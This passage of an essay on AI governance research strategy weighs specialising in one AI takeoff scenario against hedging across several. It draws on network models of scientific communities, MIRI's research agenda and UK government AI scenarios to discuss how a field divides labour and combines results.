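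His solution is to give the two tasks to different levels of the company. Business units commit to a strategy and carry it out, while headquarters manages the uncertainty by acquiring options, such as small stakes in alternatives that it can expand or drop. In AI governance, researchers would correspond to the business units. The comparison is weaker for headquarters, which can see its units and move money between them, because no office does this for the whole field.

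Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to think that research is unusually easy to divide in this way. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that compromise between open access to AI and strict control is unlikely to work as policy, but that compromise in research funding is healthy. They think current safety research neglects questions that matter if AI is a normal technology, and they want more money for those questions and for joint projects by researchers with opposed worldviews.

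The two positions are consistent, because a research budget split between two worldviews produces two sets of findings that don't undo each other, whereas two opposed policies on open models would. A government can pay for one study of how to contain superintelligence and another of how criminals use ordinary chatbots, then act on whichever proves relevant. The conflict returns when researchers campaign for their conclusions, but by then the government has more evidence to base its choice on.

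An agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows what a portfolio divided by scenario might look like. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 research questions and sorted most of them under four scenarios for how governments respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt**, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together and eventually use them
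- **US National Project**, in which the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide
- **Light-Touch**, in which companies carry on much as they do today
- **Threat of Sabotage**, in which countries slow each other down by threatening to interfere with rival projects

Barnett and Scher consider an eventual halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction, and think the other three scenarios carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Their agenda still includes questions for those scenarios, such as how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous and change to a safer one. A researcher who specialised in the national project scenario and took up that question would be preparing for their chosen scenario to fail.

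A further section, on understanding the world, collects questions that are useful in many scenarios, such as how the cost of running AI models is changing. It takes up about 3 pages, compared with 16 for the halt, 15 for the national project and 12 for the other two scenarios together. Those proportions support the critics of scenario-robust research if they reflect where the specific questions are, but the sorting understates how much the scenarios share. The question of how much transparency governments should have into private AI development, which is close to the reporting study, appears under Light-Touch, although a government trying to enforce a halt would need the answer at least as much. The question of how AI projects and governments should respond in an emergency, which the emergency protocol answers, appears under the halt.

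The agenda also shows how a portfolio can look broader than it is. All four scenarios are about politics, and Barnett and Scher expect AI to surpass the smartest humans in all of them, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. A field that covered only these four would have nobody working on a future in which AI progress levels off. Barnett and Scher also say that their own group will make progress on only a small part of the agenda, and they hope the rest will guide others. This fits Ord's arrangement if others take up that work.

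### Who should still hedge

Ord's advice suits a researcher in a field large enough to cover the other scenarios. It suits some people in smaller places less well.

Suppose a government has one official working on AI, everything else it has on the subject is worth 5 units, and each doubling of its total is equally valuable, as in the earlier calculation of risk aversion. The emergency protocol is worth as much to it as a guaranteed gain of 3.7 units. An equal split among the three projects is worth as much as a guaranteed gain of 4.7 if k is 1, so the official should prefer to split. If k is 2, the split is worth only 1.6, and any one of the projects would be better. Being alone is therefore a reason to hedge only if the official can do useful work on several subjects in a short time. The argument also holds only if the government can't use anyone else's work. A ministry in a small country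 could often adapt a protocol written in London or Washington, and its official would then need to know where to find specialists more than how to do their work.

The case for individual hedging is stronger for one-off advice. A minister may ask for a single memo and read nothing else on the subject for a year. If one specialist writes that memo and covers only one scenario, the field's other specialists can't help. The adviser has to do what Ord asks of the mayor, and describe both what to do if AI arrives within the current government's term and what to start now in case it doesn't. This takes less work than it seems to, because the adviser doesn't need to do the underlying research for each scenario. Reading and judging specialists' work probably has a lower k than producing it. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, for example, could set out the choices in their eight worlds without designing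 the institutions for each.

Specialists whose scenario fails may also have trouble finding their next job. This loss falls on the person more than on the field, so the field's interest and the researcher's can diverge. Researchers can protect themselves by hedging within their own research, but they give up much of their expected output. If k is 2, someone who gives half their time to B and half to C produces 2.7 in expected value, less than half of what they would produce on B alone. They may lose less by specialising in sequence, working on the protocol for two years and then moving to whatever the field lacks, or by choosing a specialism whose methods employers will want in any scenario. But Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining may keep scientists from moving to the fields that need them, and a fast takeoff might not leave time to change subjects.

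### Whether AI assistants make breadth cheaper

AI assistants would favour hedging only if they helped more with the early, shallow part of a project than with the later part. If they doubled everyone's output on everything, specialists would gain as much as generalists and k would stay the same. But if AI can do in an afternoon what used to take a newcomer a month of reading, one person might cover three scenarios well.

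Ord finds the best AI models useful in the way that a good university researcher is when discussing an unfamiliar topic over a beer, which is a fair description of shallow work. But he expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, and more that a non-specialist can't detect. The errors that are hard to detect matter most here, because a researcher who hedges spends most of their time outside their own specialism. He also thinks that people who delegate a four-hour task miss the understanding they would have gained by doing it. An assistant could therefore improve someone's first report on a subject while slowing their progress toward deeper work. These are one user's impressions from July 2026, and newer models may make fewer errors.

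Researchers have begun to use AI for breadth, as Mengesha's and Sarma's teams did with language models, but neither team reported a value for k.

AI might also let one researcher do the work of three people, if an assistant could do a specialist's work on governance questions and the researcher could direct enough of it. The discount for extra people would then apply to that researcher's output. Putting all of it into the emergency protocol would yield 10.8, and putting a third into each project would yield 14.7, so the researcher should hedge for the same reason that the field does. Working this way would require systems that need much less supervision than OpenAI's automated research intern. Until such systems exist, the person who supervises the AI has to know the subject well enough to see when something has gone wrong.

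## When a field of specialists leaves scenarios uncovered

A field of specialists is prepared for several futures only if its members bet on different ones, someone can see which futures nobody has chosen, and someone turns the separate results into advice a government can follow. Any of these conditions can fail even if every researcher does good work.

### Why specialists may make the same bet

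People who rely on the same forecasts tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, if 100 researchers each estimate when AI will automate AI research, their average is only as accurate as that of about two independent estimates when r is 0.5, and about nine when r is 0.1. Researchers with very different employers may still base their estimates on METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

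A shared mistake does the most damage when everyone also draws the same conclusion from it. Under the staffing example's discount for extra people, 100 researchers who all chose the emergency protocol would produce an expected value of about 31, compared with about 60 if they were divided among the three projects in the best proportions. In a slow takeoff, the undivided field would produce nothing, while the divided one would produce about 56.

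Employers and funders can narrow a field without changing anybody's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes a 2017 model by Holman and Bruner in which an industry biases a whole scientific community without corrupting any of its scientists, merely by helping those whose work suits it to have successful careers. Something similar could happen in AI governance even if everyone means well. An institute that expects very early AI will tend to hire people who agree, and a funder that expects it will tend to renew their grants. After a few years the typical researcher will expect early AI too, and outsiders may mistake this for independent agreement.

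### How sharing results can narrow a field

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has shown how a community can settle on the wrong option even when all its members are honest and reason well. In his 2010 model, scientists choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they think is better, then revises their beliefs using their own results and their contacts' results. The better method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, so a run of bad luck can easily make the better one look worse.

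Each scientist starts with two random numbers for each method, α and β, which act as counts of imagined past successes and failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n attempts it becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). Suppose a scientist working alone starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for one method, an expected success rate of 25%, and α = 3 and β = 1 for the other, a rate of 75%. If the true rates are 80% for the first and 75% for the second, the scientist will choose the second method, find that it performs as expected, and probably never discover that the first is better.

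Colleagues who are still testing the first method could correct this mistake. Zollman compared a ring, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds a central scientist connected to everyone, and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. After 10,000 rounds, scientists in the ring had agreed on the better method most often, and those in the complete network least often. In the complete network, a misleading early result reaches everyone at once. They all drop the better method, and nobody produces the evidence that would bring them back.

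Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced most of his profession that ulcers had another cause. But he had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. Few people looked again for about twenty years, and the discovery that bacteria cause most ulcers eventually won a Nobel Prize.

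Stubbornness can also protect a community. When Zollman gave the scientists much stronger initial opinions, with α and β in the thousands, the complete network did best, because nobody gave up too early and everyone eventually had enough evidence to change their mind. Stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to agree. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for a fair test of the alternatives and then ends.

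According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later studies found that the effect of fast sharing holds mainly for hard problems, where few scientists each collect little evidence and the options are almost equally good. Less communication also slows learning. A fully connected community can do better than a sparse one if its members hesitate before abandoning a theory, or if they occasionally learn about the theory they are not pursuing.

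AI governance has few researchers and little evidence, but Zollman's model applies to only part of what they study. In the model, scientists learn about a method only by using it. Evidence about the speed of takeoff arrives whatever governance researchers are doing, since METR would have assessed Anthropic even if nobody had been writing an emergency protocol. But people find out whether a treaty on AI could be verified mostly by trying to design the technology to verify it. If an influential paper wrongly persuaded the 50 or so people working on verification that it was hopeless, nobody would be left to find the mistake.

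Success in Zollman's model also means that everyone adopts the better method. A field preparing for an unknown takeoff shouldn't aim for that until it knows which takeoff is coming, so it has to stay diverse for longer than Zollman's communities do.

Having people record their own estimates before they compare them would be a better remedy than slowing the spread of METR's findings, which governments need. The four teams that produced the first image of a black hole worked separately, and could then trust the features that all four had found. Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt explains in a footnote to his comment on Toby Ord's essay that he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to other experts, so that people don't end up deferring to one another in a circle.

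### Leaving the unpopular work to others

Researchers may see that somebody should explore a neglected option and still leave it to someone else. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) studied this in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* by changing the earlier model. In their version, scientists usually work on the hypothesis that looks better but sometimes test the other one, and each decides how often. When each scientist explores as much as is best for them individually, the community explores too little.

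Specialists leave scenarios uncovered because everyone shares the information from exploring them, but only the explorer loses time on their main work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month spent on an unpopular scenario sets a researcher's main work back by 2 units of progress and teaches each of ten people in the field, including the researcher, something worth 0.5. The field gains 5 units and loses 2, but the researcher gains only 0.5 for the same loss, and so stays with the popular scenario.

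Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging risky and unpopular science would improve results in some situations. Kitcher and Strevens are more optimistic, arguing that competition for credit helps scientists spread out across methods. Both views can be right, because a prize for the first discovery rewards scientists for choosing an uncrowded method but not for ruling out a bad one.

A purely altruistic researcher would count the benefit to all ten people and do the work. Many people in AI governance chose the field for altruistic reasons, which should make the problem milder there than in the model. But they also need jobs, which are harder to find after two years of work on an unpopular scenario.

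### Followers, mavericks and a coding error

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated the kind of unexplored landscape that Weisberg prefers as a picture of research. It has two hills, and the height of each point is the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Scientists search it in one of three ways:

- **Controls** look for higher ground and ignore what everyone else has found.
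- **Followers** look for approaches nearby that others have already tried and that are better than their own.
- **Mavericks** also learn from what others have tried, but prefer approaches that nobody has visited.

A community of followers did worse than one whose members ignored each other, and a community of mavericks did best. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive. For that reason, and because being a maverick may take more resources, Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a mixture of the two in many fields.

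In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson later found errors behind these results, including one in the computer code. They argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy and that the model had not shown any reason to divide labour. In their simulations, scientists who chose approaches similar but not identical to those of successful neighbours could do better than mavericks.

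Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that the original model implied everybody should be a maverick, a result she attributed to implausible assumptions. In her version, some scientists look for approaches very different from anyone else's, while others work close to existing approaches without copying them. A mixture of the two does better than either alone if scientists can change their approach easily enough and know enough about what others are doing. Another critic, Pöyhönen, found that mixtures help on difficult landscapes with many peaks but not on easy ones like the original model's.

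These models are too simple to show what share of a field should be mavericks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that abstract simulations need checking against real science before anyone draws lessons from them, and the coding error shows that their programs need checking too. The original model also keeps the landscape fixed. In AI governance, a fast takeoff would make some approaches more important and others less, so an approach that looks unimportant today may be the most important one in two years.

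Thoma's conditions are more useful, because they describe things a field can change. Researchers can learn methods that transfer between scenarios, and they can publish what they are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg found in a model that self-organising scientists divide their labour badly when they can't see what others are doing.

### What is the field working on?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how AI governance staff or money are divided among scenarios. The estimate of 50 people covers only one subject, and the page counts in MIRI's agenda reflect only what one organisation would like others to study. Funders also tend to describe their grants by subject rather than by scenario. EA Funds, for example, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launching a Transformative AI Fund for technical safety and AI governance. The new name indicates a broad premise about AI, but it doesn't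 show how many grants will depend on transformative AI arriving early or on a fast takeoff.

Without such figures, the debate rests on impressions. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early arrival, though he admits he can't confirm it. He bases this on his observation, in an essay for Forethought, of many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Pleas are a poor measure of effort, since people may plead for exactly the work that isn't being done.

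One reader replied to the essay with the opposite impression, that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay advanced AI. Solving alignment is less likely if AI comes soon, so a field hedging against that would put more effort into gaining time. The reader had also seen almost no research reports on other problems that covered how to solve them if timelines were short. In this reader's view, such research assumes that AI will come late, whether or not the researchers realise it.

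The two impressions are partly about different things. Someone who develops alignment methods because they expect AI by 2028 would say they are working on short timelines, but the reader would say the work can succeed only if AI takes longer. Neither a project's subject nor its author's forecast reveals which scenario it would help in. That depends on when the results would be needed and whether they could be ready by then.

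Another reader questioned Greenblatt's view that work aimed at early AI does little harm if AI comes late. The reader thought that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward themselves. If so, a field that collectively bets on early arrival risks strengthening that justification as well as wasting effort.

Better estimates of how many people are preparing for each scenario would affect individual decisions. In the earlier example, an extra person did twice as much good by joining the 20 people preparing for an unlikely fast takeoff as by joining the 200 preparing for a slow one. If the smaller group had 50 members, the slow takeoff would be the better choice, because 0.1/50 is less than 0.5/200. A researcher with good probabilities can therefore still make the wrong choice if their estimate of a group's size is off by a factor of two or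 three.

Funders could collect the figures with little extra work by asking every applicant when someone would have to use the results, what speed of takeoff the project assumes, and what the work would be worth if that assumption were wrong. Applicants would have some incentive to claim that their work is useful in every scenario, so reviewers would have to check the answers. If funders published only the totals, researchers could see which scenarios nobody is working on without individual applicants being exposed.

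### When the specialists disagree

Even when specialists cover every scenario, a government can still lack usable advice. Suppose a minister asks two of them who should have the power to halt a training run. The specialist in fast takeoff wants one official to have that power in advance. The specialist in slow takeoff wants an inspectorate that has to give reasons and hear appeals. Both answers may be right for their scenarios, but the minister has to write one law.

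The staffing example assumed that the values of different projects add up, so that one person on the protocol and one on the inspectorate together produce 10.7. If the two plans conflict and the government must commit to one now, it should choose the protocol, which is worth 5.9, and the specialist on the inspectorate will have added nothing.

A rule for switching between the plans can recover most of the loss. Suppose the government can keep both plans ready, then follow the protocol if the evidence points to a fast takeoff and use the inspectorate if it doesn't. If the evidence is right with probability a in every scenario, the expected value is 0.9 + 8.9a. That is 9.8 with perfect evidence, the same as for a researcher who learns the true scenario before choosing, and about 8 with evidence that is right 80% of the time. The rule is worth having whenever the evidence is right more than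 56% of the time and arrives early enough to act on.

Somebody has to write that rule, but neither specialist is well placed to do so, because it requires knowing which parts of the two plans conflict, which parts they share, and what evidence should trigger the change. The reporting study would help supply that evidence, so it is worth more in a field that also contains the other two projects than it would be alone. Comparing one project with another misses this added value.

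Specialists may also stop listening to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by O'Connor and Weatherall in which scientists share all their evidence honestly but treat results as less certain when they come from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. The community can end up permanently divided. Two people who have spent five years on fast takeoff and slow takeoff respectively are likely to have beliefs that far apart, so it may help if the person who combines their work belongs to neither group.

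### Who could combine the results

Funders have the most direct influence, because they can pay somebody to study a scenario that nobody has chosen. They can also offer longer contracts to researchers who study unpopular scenarios, to offset the career risk. When reviewers disagree about which premises are plausible, a funder could reject the weakest proposals, fund the strongest and draw lots among the rest. This would protect some projects from the reviewers' shared opinions.

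But funders can also cluster around one forecast, as researchers do. If they all followed Forethought's advice to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, their money would cluster around one date. Having several independent funders prevents this only if they know what the others support.

Independent synthesis teams can compare the specialists' assumptions, as Sullivan and Feldman did for American strategy. These teams are free to criticise a government's plans, but nobody has to use their work, and they depend on the same funders as the specialists.

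State foresight units, which help governments think about the long term, have better access to officials. Britain's GO-Science, for example, produced its 2026 scenarios with the government's AI Security Institute and technology department. The scenarios were meant to give the whole government a shared baseline, so that departments don't unknowingly plan for incompatible futures.

Its method also shows how such a unit decides which futures to cover. For a first set of scenarios in 2023, GO-Science drew on more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The 2026 version keeps largely the same uncertainties but separates job losses from AI adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to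 it.

| Scenario | AI's ability in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little disruption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Considerable job losses; security measures struggle with many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Many new jobs; international standards keep most systems secure |
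| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses; most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses; severe risks from misaligned systems; competitors neglect safety |

The table is useful for checking which scenarios a field covers. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of capability, so a portfolio sorted only by the speed of AI progress would treat them as one scenario. Yet Open Frontier requires containing the harm from widely available models, and neither the emergency protocol nor a national inspectorate would help much with that. MIRI's four scenarios would all fall under Take-Off or go beyond it.

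The scenarios are of limited use for combining advice. They end in 2030, so they can't distinguish a takeoff in 2035 from one that never comes. They also leave out any action by the British government, so they are suitable for testing policies but contain none to combine. GO-Science asks each department to work out what the scenarios mean for its own subject, so two departments could start from the same scenario and write conflicting plans.

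Such work also goes out of date quickly. The government published the first set of scenarios in April 2025, about two years after the work began, and AI had advanced by then. The new edition, published in June 2026, reports METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It came out before that autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. The two scenarios in which progress slows now look less likely than they did in June, but GO-Science gave no probabilities to revise.

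### Robust research as a specialism

Much of what people call scenario-robust research consists of combining other people's results across scenarios, which takes skill. Specialists in this work would look for conflicts between plans, shared needs, missing scenarios and evidence that should make a government change course. They would need time to learn to do this, as other specialists do, and the field would need only a few of them.

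This also explains why some robust advice is so bland. GO-Science lists findings that hold widely across its scenarios, for example that AI will become more capable, obstacles will slow its adoption, and the leading companies will probably keep their dominance. These are reasonable expectations, but a minister would need to know much more before acting on them. A team that combines scenarios without specialist work to draw on can say little that is more specific.

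However, the reporting study is not synthesis, because it requires as much expertise in accident reporting and company law as the protocol requires in emergency powers. A field therefore needs people who study one widely useful measure as well as people who compare the measures others propose.

The order in which a field hires researchers matters. A rule for switching between plans is worth nothing if the protocol is the only plan. Once the inspectorate is also under way, and the two plans conflict, the rule is worth up to 3.9 units with perfect evidence, almost as much as the reporting study's 4. With evidence that is right 80% of the time, it is worth about 2.1. Synthesis is therefore a sensible job for the fourth person in a small field, after the reporting study has started to produce that evidence.
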